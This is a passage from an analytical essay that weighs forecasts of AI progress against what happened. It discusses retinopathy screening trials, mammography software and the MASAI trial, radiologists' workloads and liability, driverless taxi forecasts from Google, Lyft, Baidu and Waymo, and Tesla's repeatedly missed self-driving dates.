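The model remained accurate in the clinics. In *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. For sight-threatening retinopathy, the model's sensitivity was 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for the regional retina specialists who checked every image. Specificity was about 95% for both. Google helped fund the trial and several of its staff took part, but a separate panel of retina specialists set the correct answers.

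This trial appeared two years after the study of the nurses, but it probably tested the same software at about the same time. It enrolled its patients between December 2018 and March 2020, and Beede says that her fieldwork ran alongside a study of the system's accuracy, which was very likely this one. The good accuracy figures are therefore probably not the result of Google fixing the problems the nurses complained about.

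In *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, a comment published with the trial, Yuan and Lee (2022) called several of the expected benefits "implied but unproven". Nobody had shown that patients who got instant results were more likely to attend their referral, or that the system saved money. They also pointed out that the ordinary graders in the Thai programme are not retina specialists, so specificity might be lower than in the trial if the workflow relied on them to check the model. But the model's advantage over ordinary graders may also be larger than its advantage over specialists.

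Google has since announced a partnership to support about 1 million AI-assisted screenings in Thailand over ten years, or about 100,000 a year. That would cover less than 4% of the health ministry's target as of 2020, which was to screen 60% of people with diabetes, or about 2.7 million, each year. Deployment has been slow even though retinopathy screening is probably the task where deep learning's early medical results have held up best.

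### Mammography software and the radiologists who used it

When a doctor makes the final decision, the result also depends on how the doctor uses the software's advice. The longest record of this comes from breast screening and predates deep learning. According to Mousa, the US Food and Drug Administration approved software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms in 1998. Early trials had found that radiologists who used it were more accurate than those working alone. From 2001, the public insurer Medicare paid radiologists $7 extra for each screening mammogram they read with such software, and by 2010 they were using it for about 74% of American mammograms.

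Researchers had collected 430,000 screening mammograms taken between 1998 and 2002 from 200,000 women at 43 community clinics in three states. At the seven clinics that adopted the software, doctors performed 20% more biopsies and found no more cancers than before. These clinics chose to buy the software, so they are not a random sample, but Mousa says several other large studies had similar results. A review of trials found that the software did not raise the detection rate and led clinics to call back 10% more patients, while a second human reader found more cancers with slightly fewer callbacks. Medicare stopped paying the extra fee in 2018.

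Approval and payment came quickly in this case, but the system did not perform as claimed in the field. Although integration limits usually delay useful systems, a payment rule can also keep a useless one in use for 17 years.

One explanation is that radiologists trusted the software too much. In a 2004 experiment, 20 breast screening specialists read mammograms with the software's marks and found barely half of the cancers. A different group read the same films without the marks and found 68%. The gap was widest for cancers that the software had missed, which suggests that readers took the absence of a mark as a sign that the film was clean. Some of the gap may reflect differences in skill between the two groups. But a 2011 review found that clinicians who received incorrect computer advice were 26% more likely to make a wrong decision than those who received no advice.

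A radiologist working with a computer does not necessarily perform as well as the better of the two would alone. A radiologist's score on a test set is also a poor guide to their ordinary work. Mousa cites a study of 27 mammogram readers in which accuracy on a standard test set had essentially no correlation with accuracy on real patients. The sample is small, but the result casts doubt on the human scores used to judge whether a model is "human-level".

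The 1998 software was far cruder than a modern network, so its failure is poor evidence of what networks can find. It is better evidence of how people respond to a machine's advice, although the right workflow may prevent the problem.

### The Swedish screening trial

The best clinical evidence for the insiders' view comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The trial tested whether software could decide which mammograms needed the second reading. Many other countries also use two readers, including Germany, where *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* notes that screening programmes are short of radiologists.

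*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results of the trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual two readers between April 2021 and December 2022. The software, a commercial product called Transpara, scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10 (*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*). The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

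Screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, about 29% more than the 5.0 found with the usual method, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. It also cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%. The cut would have been 50% if every examination had needed only one reading, so roughly one in eight still had a second reading, ignoring the extra readings when radiologists disagree.

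The gain in detection became clearer as the trial went on. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI assistance for clinicians, reports interim detection rates for the first 80,033 women of 6.1 per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without it, a difference that just missed statistical significance.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last screening. Screening failed to find these cancers in time, and they tend to be aggressive. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other group, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial narrowly met its aim of ruling out an increase of more than 20%, but it did not show that AI reduced interval cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* described the result as "fewer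 missed cancer cases", which is true of the women in the trial, but the difference could be due to chance.

Sensitivity rose significantly, from 73.8% to 80.5%, while specificity stayed at 98.5%. Sensitivity here is the share of all known cancers that screening found, so for the AI group it can be recovered from the two rates:

6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) ≈ 0.805.

Most of the improvement came from finding more cancers at screening, an extra 1.4 per 1,000 women. Interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. The other extra cancers would have been found later or, in some cases, might never have caused harm. The European Cancer Prevention Organization's panel favours earlier detection as the explanation, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Two years of follow-up is too short to tell. Even if some of the extra cancers were harmless, the trial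 found no sign that halving the number of readings for most women made screening worse.

The older mammography software led to more biopsies without detecting more cancers, while the MASAI trial found more cancers without more false alarms. Better software is one likely reason. Another is that the trial used the software's score to direct radiologists' attention to the riskiest examinations, which two radiologists still read. The trial cannot separate the two effects.

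Hospitals can also use such software to find more cancers without saving any labour. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which two radiologists and the software each read every mammogram. If the software's score was high enough, the case went to a joint discussion even when both radiologists had cleared it. This arrangement found more cancers than two radiologists alone.

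In 2016 Obermeyer and Emanuel wrote that software could already replace the second reader of a mammogram. About ten years later, the MASAI trial supports the substance of that claim, though it kept a second radiologist for the mammograms with the highest scores. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, says that many Swedish regions have begun to adopt the method and that starting is easy because a region only has to connect the software to its existing systems. Integration evidently limits adoption much less where the law still requires a radiologist to sign every result and there are too few radiologists.

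Every mammogram in the trial was read by at least one radiologist, so the trial does not show that screening could do without them. It also means that AI could have cut the number of readings by at most 50%. AJMC, a journal on managed care, quotes Gommers as saying that the results could justify using AI to ease radiologists' workloads and free them for other clinical work.

In a study of Norwegian mammograms, the newest version of Transpara gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, compared with 87.1% for an older version. It did no better on interval cancers, which radiologists had not found at screening, giving its top score to 44.5% of them compared with 45.0% for the older version. The researchers suggest that the accuracy of software working alone may be approaching a plateau, and that the remaining gains may come from combining it with radiologists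 in better ways.

### How much of the job is reading

Reading images takes up only part of a radiologist's time, and estimates of the share differ widely. Mousa relies on a 2012 study that followed staff radiologists in three hospitals and found that they spent 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest supervising examinations, talking to other doctors and sometimes to patients, teaching, and checking which scans doctors had ordered. Langlotz gives an average of 66.7%, which also covers performing examinations.

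A reader who commented on Mousa's article objected that hospital staff are not typical radiologists, because many radiologists now work remotely and read scans all day with almost no patient contact. The objection is a good one, although the comment gives no figures for how many work this way. Hinton's model of a radiologist, the former student who read scans all day without talking to anyone, would fairly describe these remote radiologists.

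The difference matters a great deal for employment. Suppose that software took over all the reading and that the other work for each scan stayed the same. If reading is 36% of the job, the number of scans would have to grow by a factor of

1 / (1 − 0.36) ≈ 1.56

to keep the same number of radiologists busy. If it is 66.7%, the number would have to triple. For someone who does nothing but read, no growth in scanning would be enough.

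Growth on the smaller scale has a precedent. In the early 2000s hospitals replaced film with digital images, and Vancouver General Hospital's radiologists became 27% more productive on plain X-rays and 98% more productive on CT scans within a year. Mousa reports that imaging per 1,000 insured Americans rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008 and that no radiologists lost their jobs. The median time to report an X-ray for a patient sent home from an emergency department also fell from 76 hours to 38, and doctors order more scans when results come back quickly.

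Scanners also became faster in those years, so not all of the growth came from faster reading. A radiologist also still had to look at each digital image. The precedent therefore supports elastic demand when software helps radiologists, but it is much weaker evidence of what would happen if software read scans alone.

### Clearance, liability and insurance

American law sets a much higher standard for imaging software that works without a physician than for software that assists one. The FDA clears most imaging software as an assistive tool, so a licensed physician must still read the scan and sign the report. The maker of an assistive tool has to show only that it performs as well as tools already on sale. The maker of software that works without a physician must show that it will reject any scan it cannot read reliably, such as a blurred image or one from an unusual scanner. The stricter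 rule is sensible because a hidden fault could harm thousands of patients before anyone noticed.

IDx-DR, a retinopathy screener made by Digital Diagnostics, is one of the few products that the FDA has cleared for autonomous use. According to Mousa, the conditions are narrow:

- The patient must be an adult who has never had a diagnosis of retinopathy.
- The clinic must take two photographs centred on the macula, the middle of the retina, of at least 1,000 by 1,000 pixels.
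- If glare, a small pupil or poor focus spoils the image, the software must stop and refer the patient to an eye specialist.

The last condition requires a system to refuse doubtful images, which frustrated the nurses in Thailand. Refusing them makes the system safer but saves less labour, and a maker who lowers the threshold for accepting images to please the clinic takes on more risk. Michael Abramoff, the eye doctor who founded the company behind IDx-DR, praised Google for studying the clinics' workflow and told MIT Technology Review that "there is much more to health care than algorithms".

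Liability for mistakes remains unsettled after clearance. Diagnostic errors account for about a third of American malpractice payouts, and insurers fear that one faulty program could produce many claims at once. Mousa reports that standard contracts now often cover only readings that a licensed physician has reviewed, and that the insurer Berkley has a clause called an "Absolute AI Exclusion". Digital Diagnostics promises to compensate clinics for its software's errors if the clinics have followed the FDA's conditions. This is practical for a product that answers one question about one kind of photograph, but a company whose software read every kind of scan would take on far more risk.

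These obstacles matter more because hospitals do not yet find the tools indispensable. Mousa cites a 2024 estimate that 48% of radiologists used any AI in their practice. In a 2025 survey, only 19% of respondents who were piloting or using AI in radiology reported a high degree of success with it.

### The dispute over Mitchell Katz's claim

In 2026 Mitchell Katz, a doctor who buys these systems as head of New York City's public hospitals, said that "we could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment". Seth quotes him in a reply, *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*, and says health system leaders believe only regulation prevents this. They point to the cost savings and to AI's results in screening mammography.

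Katz is not an insider, but unlike Hinton's, his claim comes from someone who knows what a radiologist costs and what a hospital needs. Hinton admits he did not know these things. Katz also has an obvious interest in lower costs. Seth has opposing interests as a radiologist and an executive of Rad AI, whose software assists radiologists.

Seth's best argument is about responsibility. A radiologist who signs a report is clearly responsible for any error in it. If software produced the report, the hospital and the vendor could each blame the other, and vendors currently disclaim responsibility for diagnoses. He adds that today's tools that look for a single finding cannot relate what a scan shows to the patient's history and earlier scans.

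His argument about money is weaker. He says that radiologists' salaries are less than 1% of hospital operating costs, while administration is nearly a third of American healthcare spending. These percentages are shares of different totals, and high administrative spending is no reason to ignore savings elsewhere. For a hospital system short of radiologists, the wait for a reading may also matter more than its cost.

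Mammography is the natural place to test Katz's claim, and MASAI only partly supports it. In this Swedish trial, one radiologist instead of two read most examinations. American clinics usually have only one radiologist read a screening mammogram, so removing one would leave none, which MASAI did not test. Its results make it plausible that software could safely read the lowest-risk mammograms alone, but confirming this would take a trial in which no radiologist read them.

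Beyond mammography, the claim depends on general models that take in both images and text and could, in principle, describe everything in a scan. The need for a separate model for every finding has limited the field since 2016, and general models would remove it if they worked well enough. Mousa expects them to widen the range of scans that AI can handle. Seth says they "show promise" but still have significant gaps, and he gives no test results showing how large the gaps are. He thinks it highly likely that software will eventually be able to interpret scans on its own, so he does not rule out Katz's conclusion in the longer run.

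## Forecasts that driverless taxis would be common by about 2020

Most of the people who forecast driverless cars worked for companies that meant to build or use them, so they had some power to make their forecasts come true. Hinton had no such influence over hospitals. The driverless car forecasts are also harder to judge because they are difficult to separate from what the companies intended to do, and a company may drop a plan simply because it has run out of money.

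The table covers companies other than Tesla, whose chief executive, Elon Musk, has set a new date almost every year.

| Date | Source of the claim | Statement | Type | Deadline | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 | Sergey Brin, Google | People could "count on one hand the number of years" until they could experience the cars | Forecast | 2017 | Came true in one area in 2020 |
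| March 2015 | Chris Urmson, Google | His son would get a driving licence in four and a half years, and his team was "committed to making sure that doesn't happen" | Aim | Late 2019 | Missed |
| December 2015 | Wang Jing, Baidu | "We have set a target to commercialize our operations in the next three years", with mass production in five | Plan | 2018 and 2020 | Missed |
| August 2016 | Ford | A "high-volume, fully autonomous SAE level 4-capable vehicle in commercial operation in 2021" | Plan | 2021 | Abandoned |
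| September 2016 | John Zimmer, Lyft | Autonomous fleets "will account for the majority of Lyft rides within 5 years" | Forecast | 2021 | False |
| January 2018 | General Motors, owner of Cruise | Mass production of driverless cars without steering wheels or pedals (paraphrase) | Plan | 2019 | Abandoned |

Brin, Google's co-founder, made the remark at the signing of a Californian law on testing self-driving cars. Mountain View Voice (2012) and Garnier (2012), in *Google’s self-driving cars get green light*, both recorded it. Chea (2012), in *California governor signs driverless cars bill*, reported a later date from the same event, that autonomous vehicles would be commercially available within a decade. The two dates are compatible, because people might try the cars years before they went on sale, but they lead to very different verdicts on the forecast.

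Urmson, who ran Google's project, was half joking about his son. According to the transcript of his talk, *How a driverless car sees the road*, he had just said it was "hard to say" when the cars would arrive. MyJoyOnline reported the remark as a plan to make the technology standard on roads within five years. But Urmson had also said Google wanted to commercialise the cars by 2020, according to Korosec (2016) in *Baidu Wants to Bring Self-Driving Cars to the Masses by 2021*.

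Baidu repeatedly pushed back its deadline for self-driving vehicles. *Baidu 'self-driving' cars to hit roads in 3 yrs* (Meng, 2015) quotes Wang's original three-year target, which applied to buses according to The Star (2015). Nine months later, Baidu's finance chief was still promising commercial vehicles in three years and mass production in five (Fortune, 2016). In March 2018, nine months before the first deadline, Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, said self-driving cars would reach China's roads in "three to five years". *China to see driverless cars in 3-5 years* (Oman Observer, 2018) also reports that a Chinese minister had just said eight to ten. Baidu has since opened driverless taxi services in several Chinese cities, so Li's forecast was much more accurate than Wang's targets.

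Wang also forecast that about 80% of new vehicles would have "self-driving technologies" within ten years. He may have been roughly right if the phrase includes software that keeps a car in its lane while the driver watches, but he was badly wrong if it means driverless operation.

Zimmer made the boldest forecast, that most rides would be driverless by 2021. In his essay, reprinted as *Lyft Co-Founder*, he also wrote that private car ownership would "all-but end" in major American cities by 2025. CNNMoney's *Lyft's 10-year plan* (2016) reports that he expected every Lyft ride to be autonomous within ten years, a deadline that passed in September 2026. According to Digital Trends, he allowed for a "hybrid network" of cars with and without drivers for five to ten years, but his forecast for 2021 was still wrong. Quartz notes that Lyft moved the date for a majority to 2029 in its 2019 share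 offering, and that date has not yet arrived.

### DARPA's races, Google's test drives and image recognition

Much of the early optimism came from three contests for driverless vehicles held by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In 2004 none of the 15 entrants finished a 142-mile desert course, and the best covered only about seven miles, according to *Your Autonomous Vehicle Ride Might Take a While* (Rinehart, 2024). Five vehicles finished the race the next year. In 2007 six completed an urban course that required them to obey traffic laws and merge with other vehicles. Urmson was the winning team's director of technology in 2007, according to his Senate testimony, *Testimony of Dr. Chris Urmson* (2016), and he joined Google's project in 2009.

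The vehicles went from total failure to driving in traffic within about three years, which made further rapid progress seem likely. But the contests compared vehicles with each other, so they did not establish even the first of the four claims, that the system beats people on the test. A 60-mile course is also far too short to contain many of the rare situations that make up the long tail.

Google then began testing on public roads. Chea reports that by September 2012 the company claimed more than 300,000 miles of self-driving without an accident, and SXSW (2016) gives a figure of more than 1.3 million miles by March 2016. Drivers sat in the cars throughout, ready to take over. Baidu had much less evidence from testing. Meng reports that it announced its targets a week after completing a test drive, and Korosec reports that the route was only 30 kilometres long.

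Deep learning contributed more to the later forecasts than to Brin's, which came before the announcement of the 2012 ImageNet results. In 2015 Urmson described how Google used data on hundreds of thousands of pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles to recognise new ones and predict how they would move. *Ford announces plans for fully autonomous cars in high-volume available in 2021* (Electrek, 2016) reproduces Ford's announcement, which included the purchase of a computer vision company with expertise in deep learning. Korosec expected much of the driving software to come from Baidu's Silicon Valley office, which Andrew Ng led. Ng had illustrated his one-second rule with the example of judging whether a car is about to hit a pedestrian.

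Better image recognition solved part of the problem, because a car has to recognise that the shape at the kerb is a person. But it also has to act sensibly when nobody could tell what that person will do next, and identifying the person correctly is not enough to decide whether to brake. Urmson showed his audience a pedestrian who might or might not have been stepping into the road.

### Why takeover rates were a poor measure

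Developers also found it encouraging that test drivers rarely had to take control. According to the Mountain View Voice, Brin said in 2012 that Google's cars had gone "about 50,000 miles or so" without a safety-critical intervention, but that this was not good enough. Urmson later said that human drivers make a mistake that leads to an accident about once every 100,000 miles. On those figures, the cars could easily have seemed halfway to human reliability already.

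Brin's figure can't be compared directly with the takeover reports that California later collected, because the reports count takeovers that his figure left out. His figure covered only safety-critical interventions, and he mentioned that the software required the driver to take control in construction zones. Google's first report to California covered 341 takeovers in about 424,000 miles, or one every 1,244 miles. A direct comparison would absurdly imply that the cars were 40 times worse in 2015 than in 2012.

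Even with a fixed definition, a company can improve its rate by testing on easier roads. Urmson said that moving from freeways to city streets made the problem far harder, so a company that made the move could see its rate worsen while its software improved. The rate also depends on the test driver, because a nervous driver takes over when the car would have coped, and an inattentive one fails to take over when the car needs help. Google's reported rate fell from about 0.8 takeovers per 1,000 miles in 2015 to 0.2 in 2016. The software very probably improved in that year, but the fall alone was not enough to establish how close the cars were to working without drivers.

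The most important test of a driverless car is what it does when it needs help and nobody is there to take the wheel. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, now runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that the company's remote staff helped cars in California 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, or 4.9 times per 1,000 miles. These stops are not equivalent to takeovers, but they show that a car can need help often and still work without a driver, as long as it can stop safely and wait. A car that needs help far less often could still be unfit for the same service if it failed at speed.

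### Insiders who gave longer dates

Urmson gave a much wider range in March 2016, a year after the remark about his son. Speaking in Texas, he said it was "maybe three years, maybe it's thirty years", depending on where people lived, according to The Next Web's *Great Techspectations* (2016). Korosec's *Google at SXSW* (2016) summarises his message as being that the technology would come out incrementally, which was correct. Such a wide range was unlikely to be wrong, but his reason for it was useful because it meant that a city with the right conditions could have the cars decades before another.

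Gill Pratt, who ran Toyota's research institute, said in January 2016 that the industry was measuring reliability in millions of miles and needed "trillion-mile reliability", according to Toyota Research Institute's *TRI CEO Dr. Gill Pratt presents at the 2016 CES* (2016). A year later he said that nobody in the car or technology industries was close to Level 5. Ashley (2017), in *SAE Level 3 ‘hand off’ challenging AI researchers*, quotes him as saying that this level means full robotic control everywhere, at any time and in any conditions, and would take many years of research.

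Pratt's 2017 remark, often contrasted with the short forecasts, was about Level 5, in which a car needs no driver anywhere. Ford's plan was for Level 4, in which a car needs no driver within a limited area or set of conditions. Brown reports in *Toyota Claims Self-Driving Cars "Not Even Close" to Launch* that Pratt himself expected the first self-driving cars around 2020. Waymo's taxis work only within mapped service areas, so Pratt was right about Level 5, and his date for the first cars was roughly right too.

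Two company heads also gave longer dates. Quartz quotes Carlos Ghosn of Renault-Nissan as expecting an autonomous car in cities by 2020 but "probably 2025 for the driverless car". The 2025 date fits Waymo's progress better than most forecasts from 2016 do. Travis Kalanick of Uber called the change a "multi-decade transition" in 2014 and reassured drivers that he would see them in 2035.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, published dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has scored them each January since. He named the earliest year in which he thought each thing could happen:

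- 2021 for a driverless taxi service with fixed stops in one major American city
- 2025 for similar services in ten cities
- 2028 for such services in 50 of the 100 largest cities
- 2032 for a service that picks people up and drops them off wherever they like, even within a restricted area.

Brooks's dates for one city and for ten matched the pace of expansion well. His last date was much too late, because Waymo had opened its service to riders across San Francisco by September 2024. As Brooks has stressed in his scorecards, remote staff still help the cars, but they do not watch over each car ready to take over the driving, so the service meets the standard for driverless operation. He was more accurate than Zimmer about how far the cars would spread, but too pessimistic about how well they would work where they were available.

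### Closures and sales

The industry began to retreat in 2018, after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking at her phone. Quartz reports that Ford's chief executive, Jim Hackett, admitted in 2019 that "we overestimated the arrival of autonomous vehicles", and that Cruise put off its taxi service that year without naming a new date. Uber disposed of its self-driving unit in 2020 and Lyft closed its project in 2021. In 2022 Ford and then Volkswagen withdrew from Argo AI, which they had jointly backed.

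Rinehart attributes much of this to the pandemic, which pushed ride-hailing companies to cut costs. That is at most part of the explanation, since Hackett's admission and Cruise's delay came before the pandemic. The cars were also expensive. An industry founder quoted in Brown's *How Elon Musk, Waymo, and Uber All Over-Promised on Autonomous Driving* said that one cost $500,000 to $1 million to build in 2018, and that the cars still struggled in most everyday situations. A company can tolerate either high costs or poor performance much more easily than both together.

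Several companies had also chosen not to develop an intermediate product to sell. Ford told Durbin (2016), in *Ford says it will have a fully autonomous car by 2021*, that it had given up on reaching autonomy through driver assistance because its engineers could not keep drivers ready to take over. Google had the same problem in 2013, when it lent cars to 100 employees and one man turned round to search for a laptop and a charging cable while the car drove at 65 miles per hour. Going straight to a driverless car was sensible on safety grounds, but it meant years of spending before the first fare. Rinehart cites an estimate that total investment in autonomous vehicles had reached at least $160 billion by late 2022.

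Cruise came closer than most companies. It was running driverless taxis in San Francisco in October 2023, when a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and dragged her 20 feet. California suspended the company's licence to operate. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024, about five years after the date in its plan.

### Waymo's growth and the lag

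Waymo began charging for rides in Arizona in 2018, at first with safety drivers. In October 2020 it opened a driverless service to the public in the Phoenix area, which Rinehart describes as the first by any company. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that Waymo was serving 14 cities by 2 September 2026, after it began admitting the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa. The following month Waymo announced nearly 250 square miles of extra coverage in five areas where it already operated, according to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026).

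The most detailed recent figures come from California's regulator. Hubbard calculates from them that Waymo provided about 357,000 driverless rides a week in the state in September 2026, 50% more than a year earlier and its highest figure there. But rides in the third quarter were 3% lower than in the second, partly because the company stopped using freeways for more than two months.

Cars had no rider aboard for 47.9% of their miles in the third quarter, up from 41.1% in the second. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, that cars may have been preparing for new areas, or that the freeway pause may have left them badly placed, but he says he cannot tell which from the data. Some empty driving is normal, since taxis with human drivers also travel empty between fares. But empty miles wear out cars and take up remote staff's time, and the increase suggests that putting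 more cars on the road is currently easier than filling them.

In Brin's 2012 forecast, "count on one hand" allows at most five years, so the deadline was September 2017. If he meant that members of the public could ride in a driverless car somewhere, the forecast came true in October 2020, about three years late. Predicting five years for something that took eight is fairly good for a technology that hardly existed at the time.

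If Brin meant ordinary use across the country, his forecast has still not come true and is more than nine years late. The cars operate in only fourteen cities and cover only part of each. In Chea's version, Brin forecast commercial availability "within a decade", which meant by September 2022. If service in one area is enough, Waymo met that deadline two years early.

The first reading fits Brin's words best. He spoke of people being able to "experience" the cars, and the Mountain View Voice reports that he expected the public to get the technology several years after Google's employees did. Zimmer's forecast has only one reasonable reading, because it referred to a majority of Lyft's rides.

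Law and regulation explain less of the delay here than in radiology. In 2015 California's draft rules would have banned cars without a steering wheel or brake pedal, and Korosec thought such rules might push driverless taxis to other states or countries. California nevertheless became one of Waymo's main markets. Rinehart argues that fears about legal liability were overblown, because courts and insurers already had experience with earlier driving aids. A regulator can stop a service quickly, as happened with Cruise, but Cruise's cars had already been carrying passengers for some time. Most of the delay came earlier, while companies were still trying to build a car that could drive without a human.

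### Ride-hailing and drivers' work

Waymo is still much smaller than the companies that use human drivers. Lyft reported about 828 million rides in 2024, mostly in the United States, or roughly 16 million a week. Waymo's weekly rides in California equal about 2% of that, and Uber is several times larger than Lyft. Adding Waymo's rides in other states would raise the share, but not close to a majority.

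The effect on drivers is hard to measure. Most ride-hailing drivers are self-employed and many work part-time, so a loss of work shows up as fewer fares or longer waits instead of redundancies. The number of rides does at least allow a rough upper estimate. Suppose that a human driver completes two rides an hour and works 40 hours a week, and that every Waymo ride in California would otherwise have gone to a human driver. The work lost would then be

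357,000 / (2 × 40) ≈ 4,460

full-time jobs, in a state with several hundred thousand ride-hailing drivers. The true number is probably lower, because some passengers would have driven themselves, taken a bus or stayed at home, and because Waymo needs people to clean, charge, repair and assist its cars. The losses are also concentrated in a few cities, so a driver in San Francisco could lose a good deal of income while the national figures hardly changed.

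## Tesla's yearly forecasts of cars that need no driver

Elon Musk has forecast since 2013 that Tesla's cars would soon drive themselves, and he set a new date each time one passed. *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* (Dow, 2026) describes "end of next year" as the company's standard answer for a decade. The table lists the main forecasts, all made by Musk except the two that name another source. A robotaxi is a taxi that drives itself.

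| Date | Forecast | Deadline | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Tesla would make self-driving cars (paraphrase) | 2016 | Missed |
| December 2015 | Complete autonomy in about two years (paraphrase) | End of 2017 | Missed |
| October 2016 | A Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York (paraphrase) | End of 2017 | Missed |
| 2019 | "two years from now we'll make a car with no steering wheels or pedals" | 2021 | Came true in 2026 |
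| 2019 | A million robotaxis on the road (paraphrase) | 2020 | Missed |
| July 2025 | Autonomous ride-hailing for "about half the population of the U.S." | End of 2025 | Missed |
| July 2025 | Owners' cars would drive unsupervised in some areas (paraphrase) | End of 2025 | Missed; now the second quarter of 2027 |
| January 2026 | Robotaxis in seven more metropolitan areas (company plan) | June 2026 | Three on time, two in July, two still to come |
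| May 2026 | Cars without safety monitors would become more widespread in the US (paraphrase) | End of 2026 | Came true |
| October 2026 | A clear path to millions of robotaxis within months (Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI; paraphrase) | None | Open |
| December 2026 | Unsupervised driving would work worldwide (paraphrase) | 2027 | Open |

Musk gave the 2015 date to Fortune magazine and called autonomy "a much easier problem than people think it is". Rinehart quotes that remark, the 2013 forecast and the forecast about steering wheels. IBTimes UK's *From 1,500 Cars to Just 30* mentions the million robotaxis, and MarketBeat's *Tesla Explores Possible SpaceX Combination as Cybercab Takes Center Stage* (2026) reports the newest forecast.

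The car without a steering wheel, a two-seat taxi called the Cybercab, arrived about five years late, with the first one leaving the production line in February 2026. In January 2026, Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin, Texas, with no employee in the car, eight years after the deadline Musk had set in 2015 for complete autonomy. But people who own a Tesla still have to watch the road while it drives, so if "complete autonomy" means their cars, the forecast has still not come true almost nine years after the deadline.

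Anyone who forecasts every year that something will happen next year will eventually be right, if it happens at all. If Musk's forecast for 2027 comes true, it should be judged together with his earlier misses. He also had a financial reason to keep the dates close, though that does not mean he disbelieved them. The Standard's *Tesla's once-bullish tone on robotaxis shifts*, a Reuters story from July 2026, reports that Tesla's shares traded at more than 166 times expected earnings because investors were counting on robotaxis and humanoid robots.

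### The evidence for each new date

Tesla's evidence in 2016 was a video of a Model X that seemed to drive itself. Rinehart notes that a former Tesla engineer later testified that he had helped stage it with Musk's full knowledge, and that the car had crashed. Even an unstaged video would have been weak evidence, because a company can film the same route until one attempt goes well.

Later forecasts relied on the distance that customers had driven with Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driver-assistance software, which requires the driver to watch the road. In January 2026 Musk said that safe unsupervised driving needed about 10 billion miles of data because some situations are so rare. Salkunrakentaja's *Teslan robottitaksit kolhivat neljä kertaa ihmiskuskeja useammin* (2026) reports that customers passed 8 billion miles the next month. By October the total was over 16 billion kilometres, or roughly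 10 billion miles, according to *5 млн км без единой аварии* (2026). Yet that same month Elluswamy told analysts that the main obstacles to expansion were still technological, according to ABC Color's *Tesla prevé ampliar su flota de robotaxis a millones de vehículos* (2026). Reaching 10 billion miles did not make the driver unnecessary, though Musk may have meant the figure only roughly, and engineers need time to turn data into better software.

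New software versions are another reason for optimism. Tesla began releasing version 15 in North America on 21 November 2026 and claims that it handles key safety situations 25 times better than the previous version, according to 凤凰网's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026). That figure is of little use without the previous version's failure rate. If the old version failed once in 1,000 miles, the new one would fail once in 25,000, which is still far too often for a car with no driver.

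In June 2025 Tesla opened its Austin service to riders it had picked, with an employee in each car as a safety monitor. Early reviews were glowing. Fortune (2025) quotes one rider who called a 42-minute trip "almost perfect", though the monitor had intervened once, at a railway crossing. In April 2026 Musk listed the reasons Tesla could not yet deploy more cars, and one was that they were sometimes "scared to cross railroads", as the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla robotaxis stall as Musk's self-driving hype hits real-world traffic* reports. The same kind of fault had barely affected the rider's trip because a monitor was in the car.

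### Why the supervisor hides the failures

When a supervised car makes a mistake, the driver usually corrects it and the trip ends safely. The crash rate therefore measures the software and the driver together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software makes a mistake that would cause a crash every 5,000 miles, and that drivers catch 99 out of 100 of them. The distance between crashes is then

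5,000 / 0.01 = 500,000 miles.

That matches the human rate of one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles. Boshouwers takes this rate, in *Tesla’s Robotaxis 4 Times More Accident-Prone than Human Drivers*, from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator. Without the driver, the same software would crash a hundred times as often.

Tesla claims that supervised driving with its software is seven times safer than human driving. The company acknowledges that the comparison involves unavoidable assumptions, for instance about crashes that nobody reports to the police. Even if the figure were exactly right, it would provide very little evidence about how safely the software drives unsupervised.

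An owner's experience can't settle the question either. At the human rate of one crash per 500,000 miles, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would crash about once every 42 years. A car that crashed ten times as often would still go about four years between crashes, so its owner could honestly report years of perfect driving. The impressions of 1.7 million paying users are good evidence about driverless operation only if somebody also counts the mistakes those users corrected.

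Tesla has drawn the same distinction with regulators. Its "robotaxi" rides in the San Francisco Bay Area have a human driver, although customers book them in the same app as the Texas ones. In November 2025 Tesla's regulatory lawyer, Casey Blaine, told California's regulator that the software in those cars was "not designed to operate without the presence and monitoring of a human driver", according to the Los Angeles Times.

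### From a general solution to one city at a time

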